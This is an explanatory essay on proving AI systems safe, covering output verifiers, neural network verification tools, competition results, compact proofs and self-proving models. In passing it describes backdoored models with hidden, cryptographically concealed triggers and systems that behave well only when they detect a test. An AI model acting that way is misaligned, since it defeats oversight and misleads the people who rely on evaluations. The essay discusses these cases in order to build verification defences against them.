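# Safety guarantees for general-purpose AI: checking outputs instead of internal states, and why quantitative bounds remain out of reach

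## What a quantitative safety guarantee is, and the proposal to check outputs

A quantitative safety guarantee for an AI system is a proof that the system always meets a stated safety requirement, or a proven upper limit on the probability that it does not. Aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices already have to pass very strict safety certification, and some researchers think the most capable AI systems should meet standards at least as strict. They doubt that testing alone can show that a system meets such standards. The inner workings of large AI systems are also hard to interpret, even for the people who build them. One proposal is therefore to check the system's outputs instead of its inner workings. The system would produce something that a simple program can check, such as a proof, a piece of software or a plan with supporting evidence, and people would rely on the check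 instead of on the system.

### How a neural network gets its behaviour

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the 75 experts who contributed to this interim report, which governments had agreed to support at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit in November 2023. General-purpose AI includes the large language models behind chatbots and the agents that companies build on them. A model is the mathematical core, and a system is the product built around it, including its interface and content filters. For example, GPT-4 is a model, and the ChatGPT app is a system.

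A general-purpose AI model is built around a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies them by weights, combines the results and passes them on. Developers choose how the layers are arranged, but a training procedure sets the weights and other adjustable numbers, known as parameters. The largest models can have trillions of them. The procedure might give the network the first 500 words of a Wikipedia article and have it predict the next one. The predictions are random at first, but after each error the procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct word more likely. It repeats this over huge amounts of text for weeks or months. Developers then train the model on examples and ratings from people to make its answers more useful and acceptable.

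People write every line of an ordinary program, usually for a reason, so a reader can ask what a line is for. When a neural network refuses a request for bomb-making instructions, the refusal comes from a great many parameters that nobody set by hand, not from a line telling it to refuse. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those parameters compute. By May 2024 they had thoroughly explained very small networks doing very simple tasks, but Bengio and his fellow experts did not yet consider the method competitive for practical applications.

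### Three forms of guarantee

A safety guarantee must start with a specification, which is a precise, machine-readable statement of what a particular system must or must not do. For example, a specification might require that a robot arm never enter the space where a person is standing. A verifier is a program that examines the evidence for a claim, called a proof certificate, and accepts or rejects the claim. Many safety requirements concern the consequences of a system's outputs and not just the outputs themselves. These also require a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.

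*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the name "guaranteed safe AI" for approaches that combine a world model, a specification and a verifier to give a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee can take three forms, which can be compared using *p*, the probability, calculated within the world model, that the system violates its specification.

The strongest guarantee is a formal proof that the system meets the specification for all inputs, so that *p* = 0. The established method is formal verification, in which people or programs construct the proof and a machine checks it. For example, a proof that a sorting program always returns its list in order covers every list the program could receive, including lists nobody has tried.

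A sound upper bound is a number *u* together with a proof that the true probability *p* is at most *u*. A bound can be sound even if it is far from the true value. If the true probability is one in ten thousand, a bound of 30% is still sound, though few people would find it useful. Developers therefore need a bound that is both sound and low enough to be useful.

The weakest form is for cases where nobody can find a proof or define the unwanted behaviour formally. It is an estimate of an upper bound, *u*(*t*), where *t* is the number of steps the verifier has run. The estimate is guaranteed to approach a correct bound as *t* grows without limit, but at any particular *t* it may still be too low. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. At level 6, the procedure would eventually cover every possible input if it ran forever. At level 8, there is also a formula for how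 much remains uncovered after a finite run. Level 9 is a sound bound, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or higher. Without a formula for what remains uncovered, a converging estimate gives no figure that a regulator could rely on today, because it is only guaranteed to be correct in the limit.

All three forms hold relative to the world model. If the model leaves out something that matters, an outcome with zero probability in the model could still happen.

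### Test results, "safety by design" and what a number would mean

Developers mostly assess general-purpose AI by trying it on many inputs and examining the outputs. These tests find real faults, and a long run of good results is some evidence of safety, but they show only how the system behaves on inputs the testers thought to try. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated in detail over several months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its public release. They add that someone could, in theory, build a backdoor into a model, a hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger, and use cryptography to make it extremely hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

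A test comes closest to a guarantee when testers can attach numbers to its results. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to step in, then, according to the same paper, its failure rate in those conditions is probably below one per million miles. The figure would no longer apply if conditions changed, for example if other drivers began to behave more aggressively around self-driving cars once they were used to them. This kind of difference between the inputs in testing and the inputs in use is called distribution shift. A more troubling form can occur with AI, if a system detects features that only occur in tests and behaves well only when it finds them.

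The phrase "safety by design" also causes confusion because it has two senses. In the strict sense, a system is safe by design if a guarantee follows from how its makers built it, rather than from later tests. The expert report led by Bengio uses the phrase this way when discussing research that might yield quantitative guarantees. Its chapter on risk management also uses the phrase for an approach that puts user safety at the centre of product design, with the example of restricting access to a model, for instance by limiting how long a user can interact with it. Such a limit may well prevent some harm, but it doesn't establish what the model will do within the limit, or with what probability.

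The same chapter uses nuclear power to illustrate what such a probability would look like. Some regulators require reactor operators to produce a mathematical risk assessment and to keep the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant below one in a million. Such a rule specifies the event and lets a publicly accountable body set the threshold. The chapter gives the figure without a time period, which matters because a chance of one in a million per hour adds up to nearly 1% per year, far more than one in a million per year.

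An AI developer would face the same choices with less information. Suppose a company could prove that the chance of a harmful answer is at most one in a million per conversation. If its service handled a hundred million conversations a day, the guarantee would still allow about a hundred harmful conversations daily. The company would also have to define a harmful answer, which is much harder than defining a release of radiation. Even the nuclear figure falls short of the strictest kind of guarantee, because it is an estimate from an engineering model, not a theorem. In 2024, the experts judged that methods of quantitative risk assessment for general-purpose AI were still at a very early stage.

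### The suggestion of May 2024

The idea that checking outputs could replace understanding internal states comes from a single sentence in Bengio's interim report. After describing how little mechanistic interpretability could do for large models, the experts suggest that developers could use networks to generate explanations that people can interpret and verify, instead of interpreting the networks' internal computations. These explanations could yield quantitative safety guarantees, but the experts add that doing this efficiently is an open problem.

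A "verifiable" explanation has to take a form that a verifier could reject if it were wrong. A fluent account in plain English would not be enough. The experts warn elsewhere that simply asking a language model to explain its decisions tends to produce misleading answers.

The experts wrote that mathematical guarantees are attractive because they may hold even outside the conditions in which developers trained and tested a system. But guarantees that were both provable and useful in practice were "not possible", they wrote, with the general-purpose models and methods of the time. They cited one source for the suggestion itself, a paper by Dalrymple and colleagues that appeared in the same month. Bengio is a co-author of that paper, and its lead author was a senior adviser to the interim report, so the two documents are best read as one proposal and not as independent support for each other.

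Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already argued in *Provably Safe Systems* that people could require even an inscrutable AI to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. A checker could then validate the proof whether or not the AI shared its makers' aims, because even a highly intelligent AI cannot prove a false theorem.

### The argument in four premises

In one example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a company uses a language model to translate an old program from C into Rust. The specification requires that the two programs do the same thing and that the new one contain no security flaws of certain listed kinds. The language model, or a second AI that specialises in proofs, also supplies a proof that the translation meets the specification. The company runs the translation only if the verifier accepts the proof, and nobody needs to look inside the language model. Dalrymple and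 colleagues note that researchers had solved some simple instances of this problem, and that for programs in general even defining "the same thing" gets complicated.

This kind of check covers one output at a time. To turn it into a guarantee about a whole system, the designers must ensure that no output takes effect until the verifier approves it. They must also decide what happens after a rejection. A company can discard a bad translation and try again, but a self-driving car at speed cannot stop steering, so it needs a backup controller that people have reason to trust.

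The case for relying on such checks has four premises:

1. Checking a solution is easier than finding one.
2. The verifier can be small enough for people to trust it.
3. If the verifier accepts an output, the output has the specified property.
4. If the output has the specified property, it is safe.

If all four premises hold, it doesn't matter that no one can interpret the network, or even that it might be trying to deceive its users. But each premise needs a different kind of evidence and would do a different kind of damage if it failed.

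Checking an answer can be easier than finding it. For example, finding the two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 and 97 do takes a single multiplication. Formal proofs work similarly. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length, but a checker only has to read the one it receives. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. Theory can show how large this gap is for a given type of problem, but experiments are needed to find out whether AI systems can prove the statements that people care about. If they can't, the verifier has nothing to accept, so the scheme provides no guarantee, though it doesn't provide a false one either.

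The hope for a small verifier rests on the same Metamath checker, which is 300 lines of Python. A competent person can read 300 lines, and Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that people need to understand only the simple code that checks the proof, not the proof itself or the AI system. Tegmark and Omohundro add the condition that an AI may write the software and the proof but never the checker. The engineering evidence here is how long real verifiers are and how often people have found errors in them. Besides the verifier, the trusted base (everything that must be right for a guarantee to hold) includes the specification, the world model and the assumptions about hardware and use, none of which get shorter when the checker does.

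Even a short verifier can be wrong, so the guarantee needs a separate premise that accepted outputs have the specified property. Logicians call a verifier sound if it never accepts a false claim. Some verifiers make random choices, and these are sound up to a stated error. Mathematicians can prove that a verifier is sound as an abstract procedure, but the procedure also has to run on a physical machine and check the same output that goes into use. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, so the track record of such systems is evidence about this premise, alongside the theorems. Wrongly accepting an output is worse than failing to find a proof, because people would be trusting a false guarantee.

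No theorem can settle whether the specified property amounts to safety, because that depends on the world and on what people count as harm. It is easy to say how a computer is safer if nobody can log into it without valid credentials, or how a DNA synthesiser is safer if it cannot make certain listed pathogens. Harmful advice from a chatbot is harder to specify, because whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on any number of facts about the person who receives it, and in borderline cases people disagree about whether anyone was harmed at all. The designers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but then somebody would have to read beliefs out of the network, which checking outputs was meant to avoid.

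## Proofs about the network itself

A proof about the network itself would make output checks unnecessary, because it would cover every output the network could produce. Once training ends, a network is a fixed mathematical function, so people can prove theorems about it. Typically, they prove that whenever the input lies in one region, the output lies in another. For example, they might prove that a collision-avoidance network advises a turn whenever another aircraft is close and straight ahead. Researchers have proved many theorems of this kind, but mostly for networks far smaller than today's language models and for properties much narrower than safety.

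### Exact search and the collision-avoidance networks

Most networks in this line of research use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes max(0, *x*), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so it is linear on each side of zero. If we fix the side for every unit, the whole network becomes a linear formula, and standard software can quickly tell whether any input in the region gives a forbidden output. But a network with *n* ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of sides to check, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

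*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that avoids most of these combinations. The algorithm treats the input and output of each ReLU as two separate numbers and looks for values that would violate the property, at first ignoring the rule connecting them. It then repairs the units that break the rule, one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, one for each side of zero, only when a unit has needed repair five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough.

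They tried the algorithm on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system had used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes to turn sensor readings into advice, and its developers were exploring replacing the table with 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes in five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. Each has 300 ReLUs in six layers, which made it about ten times larger than any network researchers had verified before.

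For 42 of the networks, Katz and colleagues proved that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. A property about distant, slower aircraft held for 41 of the 45 networks, and the algorithm ran out of time on the other four. Those 41 proofs took about four and a half days of computing in total. For another property, the algorithm found an input on which a network's advice differed from the original table's, a fault the developers could fix by retraining. Another property failed on 35 networks, but people then judged the behaviour acceptable, so the mistake was in the property.

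Earlier certification work on the system had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. A network accepts a continuous range of inputs, so simulations can miss faults that lie between the tested points, but a proof can rule them out. The Reluplex proofs fall slightly short of the strictest standard because the program used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee soundness.

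They also proved that it is NP-complete to decide, for any given ReLU network and property, whether some input violates the property. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Each clause of the puzzle requires at least one of three statements to be true. If *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ are 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, then 1 − ReLU(1 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃)) is 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it fails. The network adds up these values to check whether an answer solves the entire puzzle. A method that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

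NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. The result also affects what evidence a verifier can expect. Anyone given an offending input can confirm the violation by running the network on it. But a safety guarantee requires showing that there is no violation, and nobody knows of comparably short evidence that would always suffice for that.

### Bounding the output

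A method called bound propagation needs less computation. It pushes a range of possible values through the network, layer by layer, and checks whether the final range stays within the permitted region. Its simplest version, interval arithmetic, records only the lowest and highest values each unit could take.

For example, a tiny network with two identical units might compute ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*) for an input *x* between 0 and 1. Its output is always 0. Interval arithmetic correctly puts each unit between 0 and 1, then subtracts the two ranges to get an output range from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1. This range is sound but very loose, because the calculation ignores that both units depend on the same *x*.

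Further layers can multiply the error. Suppose the next layer has two units that each apply a ReLU to this output. Both always output 0, but their computed range is 0 to 1. Now suppose every later layer has two units that each add up the two units before them. The true values stay at 0, but the computed upper limit doubles with each layer, reaching 1,024 after ten. In general, interval arithmetic multiplies the uncertainty in each input by the size of its weight and adds up the results, even where the errors would cancel out. Unless the weights are small, the overestimate grows exponentially with depth.

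One remedy is to cut the input region into pieces. If we divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal parts, interval arithmetic gives −0.1 to 0.1 for the original example on each part. With a single input, ten times the work makes the bounds ten times tighter. But dividing each input into ten parts produces 100,000 pieces for a network with five inputs, and 10³⁰⁷² for one whose input is a small colour image of 3,072 numbers.

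Better methods carry a linear formula along with each range. In the example, both units equal *x* when *x* is between 0 and 1, so the difference is *x* − *x* = 0. The formulas become approximate when a unit's input could be on either side of zero. If *x* is between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) is at least *x*/2 and at most (*x* + 1)/2. Subtracting one formula from the other puts the output between −1/2 and 1/2, which is a narrower range than interval arithmetic gives but still not exactly 0. Splitting the problem at zero gives the exact answer, because both units are 0 in one case and both equal *x* in the other. But each split can double the number of cases, so *k* splits can produce 2ᵏ of them, and in the worst case the method must again search every combination.

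The strongest tools combine the two ideas. They first compute bounds with a fast method and stop if these prove the property. If not, they split the problem and try again on each part, an approach known as branch and bound. A loose bound slows the process and may leave the property undecided, but it never leads to a false proof if the arithmetic is correct.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

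An annual competition measures the progress of these methods. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of thirteen tools. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit, and the main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (93.8%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182. It had also won the year before, against six other tools (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

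Network verification has improved greatly since 2017. The 2026 competition included 186 problems on the ACAS Xu networks, and α,β-CROWN settled all of them within the 116-second limit per problem, many in about two seconds. It also settled all 100 problems in a set that encodes logic puzzles of up to 100 variables as networks, so NP-completeness is not a practical obstacle at that size.

The share of problems solved varied a lot between benchmarks, as these results for α,β-CROWN from Ladner and colleagues show:

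| Networks | Parameters each | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
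| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters, but only 61.5% of the properties of vision transformers about two thousand times smaller. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, contain more complicated operations than a ReLU. The people who proposed the transformer benchmark had already made its networks narrow and only two or three layers deep, because full-sized ones would have been too hard to verify.

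A headline figure of 93.8% is therefore weak evidence about networks in general. The contestants voted on which benchmarks to include in the main track. Some proposers had removed the easy problems from their sets, and the time limits were short, both of which lower the score. Even with more time, some problems remain unsolved. For one new benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 problems, and it left 2,994 unsolved.

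He had even trained those networks to be easy to verify, which reduces accuracy. One was required to give the same label when every colour value in an image changed by up to 2/255 of the full range. It labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66.0%. For a network of the same design with a permitted change of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

When a tool reports a counterexample, the organisers run the network to check that it really violates the property. They have no such check for proofs, so they count a reported proof as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, far more than the winner, although it came tenth overall. ACT may be right, but the benchmark's proposers had filtered out most networks and images with known counterexamples, and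 they warn that the set may not expose unsound tools. Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues have a longer-term goal of requiring proofs that others can check.

The verifier vibecheck came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It settled 3,108 problems, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers. Tegmark and Omohundro's rule that an AI must never write the checker would rule out relying on vibecheck for the final check. It could still search for proofs if a simpler program checked them afterwards.

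A language model with a trillion parameters is about 7,000 times larger than the largest network in the table and 13 million times larger than the vision transformers. It also produces text one piece at a time, adding each piece to the input for the next, whereas the competition networks run only once. The competition results are far from a proof about such a model, and it is hard to say how much progress would close the gap, because difficulty depends on the architecture, the training and the range of inputs as well as on size.

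### Why robustness is not harmlessness

Many of these proofs concern local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input if every sufficiently similar input gets the same label. This property is useful because small, sometimes invisible changes can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. It is also easy to state precisely, which helps explain why researchers use it so often.

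The changes can be very small. In one competition benchmark, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, and the property to check is whether the network still recognises the same object in the room. The winner settled 99 of the benchmark's 100 problems. A proof of this property doesn't cover moving the camera by a metre. It also doesn't show that the label is right, because a network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust.

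The sentence classifiers come closest to the concerns people have about chatbots. One was trained to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a small network then classifies. The property to be proved is that the small network gives the same answer for every list within a box around the original sentence and its paraphrases. The tool found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 boxes, though a counterexample need not correspond to any real sentence. More importantly, the proof doesn't cover the language model. Even if the classifier were proved to recognise a question perfectly, the chatbot could still answer it dishonestly.

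ACAS Xu has better properties, because "never report 'clear of conflict' when an aircraft is directly ahead" is obviously connected to safety. But Katz and colleagues did not verify that following the system's advice avoids collisions, which also depends on how both aircraft move. They leave that to future work. Nobody has a comparable property for a general-purpose chatbot.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

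The methods so far treat the network as a large calculation, without using any understanding of how it works. Mechanistic interpretability might help, because someone who knows how a network solves a problem can ignore many details. For instance, a proof that a sorting program works follows the idea behind the program instead of listing every possible input.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on very small transformers. Each network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and is trained to return the largest. It has one layer and, going by the dimensions they give, about 8,300 parameters. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points, and on average these gave the right answer for 99.92% of all sequences.

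They then worked out how the networks do it. Each network gives more weight to larger numbers, then copies the number with the most weight. Increasing a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, while its position in the sequence hardly matters. Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into 102 ways of proving a lower limit on accuracy, and compared how much computing each needed and how good a limit it gave.

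Running the network on all 64⁴ sequences, almost 17 million, would take about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and give the exact accuracy. A shorter proof uses the explanation to consider only sequences with at most three different numbers and assumes the worst about their order. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.31%. Another proof uses more of the explanation and takes about 2²¹ operations, but guarantees only 70.2%. Some of the most drastic simplifications gave lower bounds close to zero, which are true but useless.

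The second proof shows that the network's probability of failure is at most 4.7%, while the true figure is about 0.08%. This is a sound quantitative guarantee about a trained network, but it is almost 60 times too pessimistic. It also holds only when sequences are drawn at random, with every sequence equally likely, so a user who keeps entering sequences that the network gets wrong would see it fail every time.

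The bounds get worse because the explanation is incomplete. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the network that makes attention depend on position, average accuracy barely changed, from 99.92% to 99.93%. That is reasonable experimental evidence that the part does nothing important, but a proof has to allow for the worst it could do on any input. These allowances add up across the network, much as the ranges did in interval arithmetic. Gross and colleagues call them compounding structureless errors and see them as a key challenge for the method. Better explanations led to tighter bounds, so the approach could improve as interpretability does.

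Running every input instead is not feasible for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, the number of possible prompts of 1,000 fragments has about 4,700 digits. The use of compact proofs has also shifted somewhat. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which cites further work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025), presents them as a way to assess explanations that researchers have found by other methods. A good explanation should yield a tight bound from a short proof. This is a sensible test of an explanation, but it is far from a method for certifying large models.

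Current interpretability is therefore much better at showing what causes a behaviour than at ruling one out. If switching off a mechanism changes a network's behaviour, researchers have good evidence that the mechanism matters. To rule out a harmful behaviour, they would also have to show that nothing else in the network can produce it on any input. Gross and colleagues could do something like this because their task had an exact definition and they could bound the effect of everything they had not explained. For large models, no one can yet set a useful bound, and the backdoors that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss could be designed to escape inspection, so failing to find a dangerous mechanism gives some reassurance but does not prove that there is none.

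### Rice's theorem

Some people argue that proofs are hopeless in principle, whatever the size of the network. The best-known basis for this argument is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s. It concerns programs in a general-purpose programming language, including programs that may run forever. For any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, such as never printing the password, no algorithm can always determine in finite time whether a given program has it.

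Suppose such an algorithm existed for the password property. We could then take any program *Q* and write a new program that runs *Q* silently and then prints the password. The new program prints the password if and only if *Q* stops, so the algorithm would tell us whether *Q* stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

Rice's theorem does not apply to a single run of a fixed network. Such a run always ends, and a computer can represent only finitely many inputs, so in principle someone could try them all. Katz and colleagues proved that their abstract procedure can always reach an answer given enough time. The obstacle for these networks is the amount of computation required, which is what NP-completeness concerns. Rice's theorem becomes relevant when a network is part of a larger system that can run indefinitely and store data without limit, such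 as an agent that writes and executes its own programs.

Even then, Rice's theorem only rules out an algorithm that gives the right verdict on every program. It doesn't rule out a verifier that can answer "don't know", or one that sometimes rejects safe programs. For example, a verifier could accept only programs that consist of one instruction to print an approved sentence. It would always finish and never accept a program that prints the password, but it would reject almost everything anyone would want to run. Practical verifiers try to reject fewer safe programs without accepting any unsafe ones, and the theorem doesn't quantify how well they can do.

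### The incompleteness result of 2026

A newer argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, a measure of how much information a string of symbols contains. The complexity *K*(*x*) of a string *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a string of a million random digits almost always has high complexity because printing it takes a program about as long as the string itself.

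Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, represents a single decision by an AI system as a string *x* containing the input, the output and the policy that the output has to follow. *P*(*x*) means that the output complies with the policy. Verification means proving *P*(*x*) in a fixed formal theory, a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can list. Hasan assumes that the theory is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, and that it can express claims about complexity. Hasan also assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, compliant decisions make up at least some fixed fraction of all strings of that length. Compliant decisions can therefore have arbitrarily high complexity.

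The theorem states that for every sufficiently large *n*, the theory cannot prove any statement of the form "*P*(*x*) and *K*(*x*) > *n*". Suppose it could. A short program could then search through all proofs, find the first one of such a statement and print its *x*. The program needs little more than a description of the theory and the number *n*, so its length is a constant plus a term that grows like the logarithm of *n*. For large *n*, this total is less than *n*. The program would therefore be a description of *x* shorter than *n*, which contradicts the proved statement that *K*(*x*) > *n*.

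This argument is correct and goes back to a 1974 result by Gregory Chaitin. Hasan concludes from it that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant decisions above a given complexity, but this doesn't follow. The theorem concerns proofs that a decision both complies and is complex, and the claim about complexity is enough to make the statement unprovable. A verifier only needs to prove that the decision complies, which doesn't require knowing how complex it is.

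Suppose the output is a single digit, 0 or 1, and the policy requires it to be 0. The input can be any string, so there are plenty of compliant decisions, many are extremely complex, and Hasan's assumptions hold. Yet a verifier can certify every compliant decision by checking that one digit. The same is true of any policy that a computer can check by a calculation that always ends, because a theory with basic arithmetic can reproduce the calculation as a proof.

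Hasan's proposed remedy is also hard to reconcile with his conclusion. He recommends attaching a proof to each decision and having a program check it, but he defines verification as the existence of a proof that such a program accepts. If some compliant decisions had no proof in the theory, there would be nothing to attach to them, and the remedy would fail in the cases where it was needed.

Limits of this type do exist for harder policies. If a policy requires that a program never print the password, however long it runs, any sound verifier will fail to certify some compliant programs, though it may still certify many others. This follows from Turing's result and doesn't require Kolmogorov complexity.

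### Does it follow that AI safety cannot be proved?

These theorems rule out a method that works for all systems, but they don't rule out a safety proof for a particular one. Rice's theorem applies to a verifier that must judge any program it is given. An engineer who wants a provable program has a much easier task, because they can choose one for which they know a proof. For example, they can put a fixed limit on how many times a loop repeats, which guarantees that it ends. Likewise, the company in the C-to-Rust example needs a proof only for the translation it runs.

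The theorems mean that no regulator will ever have a scanner that takes any finished AI agent, with unlimited time and memory, and always returns the correct verdict on what it will do. A regulator could instead require developers to supply the proof, and refuse approval if they can't. Some harmless systems would then be refused, and a strict rule might exclude nearly every useful system that exists today. Whether it would depends on what developers can build and prove, which has to be found out by experiment.

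## Answers that come with their own proof

A proof about a network has to cover everything the network could output. If the network instead supplies a certificate with each answer, a verifier only has to check that one answer.

Suppose someone asks a model for the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, which is the largest whole number that divides both without a remainder. The model claims that the answer is 53 and gives 1 and −1 as its certificate. The verifier then does two calculations:

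1. It divides both numbers by 53 and finds no remainder, since 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53.
2. It multiplies 212 by the first part of the certificate and 159 by the second, then adds the results: 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.

The first calculation shows that 53 is a common divisor. The second shows that no common divisor is larger, because any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53. The answer is therefore right whether the model did the arithmetic properly or guessed, and nobody had to examine the model to find that out.

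Each calculation catches errors that the other would miss. A model that claimed 106 could pass the second, because 2 × 212 − 2 × 159 = 106, but it would fail the first, because 106 does not divide 159. A model that claimed 1 would pass the first but fail the second, because 212 and 159 are both multiples of 53, so adding or subtracting multiples of them can never give 1.

### Proof-carrying code

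The computer scientist George Necula developed this idea as "proof-carrying code" in a 1997 paper and in his doctoral thesis a year later. He wanted computers to run programs from strangers safely. The owner of the computer sets a rule, for example that a program must never write to another program's memory. The sender sends a proof along with the program that it obeys the rule. Software on the owner's computer reads the program and works out a logical statement that, if true, means the program follows the rule. A checker then confirms that the proof establishes this statement.

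The owner doesn't need to know who wrote the program or whether anyone altered it on the way. If an alteration makes the program break the rule, no valid proof can exist, so the checker rejects whatever proof comes with it. The sender also does nearly all the work, since finding the proof is harder than checking it.

Necula's method originally covered narrow properties such as type safety, which prevents a program from, say, treating text as a memory address. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend it to powerful AI. In their plan, AI systems discover useful algorithms and write the code and the proofs. People write the specifications with help from AI, and hardware runs only code that has a valid proof.

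They were optimistic because AI was getting better at finding proofs. By their account, one system proved 56.5% of the theorems in the Metamath collection in 2020, and another proved 82.6% in 2022. They also expected AI to break long proofs into shorter ones, which makes the search much easier, though the difficulty is knowing where to split them. If each symbol in a proof has two possible values, there are about a trillion strings of 40 symbols, but only about two million to try if the proof splits into two separate halves of 20.

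### Completeness, soundness and verifiability

The divisor example comes from *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024), which gives a general theory of networks that prove their answers. It builds on interactive proofs, which Goldwasser and two colleagues introduced in 1985. In an interactive proof, the verifier can ask the prover randomly chosen questions.

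Suppose a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look the same to her, and a man claims that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, he can always tell, but if they are the same, he can only guess and will be right half the time. Provided he cannot see the coin, a false claim has about a one in a million chance of surviving 20 rounds.

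Amit and colleagues consider tasks in which every input *x* has one correct answer. A verifier for the task must have two properties:

- **Completeness:** some honest prover can get the verifier to accept the correct answer for every *x*, with probability 1.
- **Soundness:** for every *x*, no prover can get the verifier to accept a wrong answer with probability greater than *s*, a number called the soundness error.

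Soundness has to hold even if the prover has unlimited computing power and has read the verifier's code. The verifier must also run quickly and use less computation than the honest prover, since otherwise it could solve the problem itself. In the divisor example, the verifier needs two multiplications, one addition and two divisions, and its soundness error is zero.

They define a third property, verifiability, which belongs to the model. It is the probability that the verifier accepts the model's answer on inputs drawn from a given distribution. A model with a verifiability of at least β is "β-self-proving" and therefore answers correctly with probability at least β − *s*.

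Verifiability is an average over questions, while soundness applies to every question. If a model scores 90% on an algebra test, a student who asks it a new question can't tell from that score whether the answer is wrong. With a sound verifier, she can check that answer. Soundness also holds under distribution shift. If people start asking harder questions, the model may prove fewer of its answers, but the limit on the verifier's chance of accepting a wrong one stays the same.

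A soundness error of 1% means that the verifier accepts any given wrong answer with probability at most 1%. The share of accepted answers that are wrong can be much higher. If a model solves and proves only one question in a thousand, the verifier could accept about ten of its 999 wrong answers for every right one, so around 90% of the accepted answers would be wrong. Retrying after a rejection also gives a wrong answer more chances to be accepted. The verifier can solve both problems by repeating the interaction with fresh random choices and accepting only if every repetition succeeds. Ten repetitions reduce a 1% error to one in 10²⁰.

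### Training a network to prove its answers

A good verifier is useless unless some network can satisfy it. Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train such a network. In transcript learning, an ordinary algorithm produces many correct answers with valid certificates, and the network learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the network produces its own answers and certificates, and training makes the pairs that the verifier accepts more likely. This method needs no examples, but it only works if the network already succeeds some of the time.

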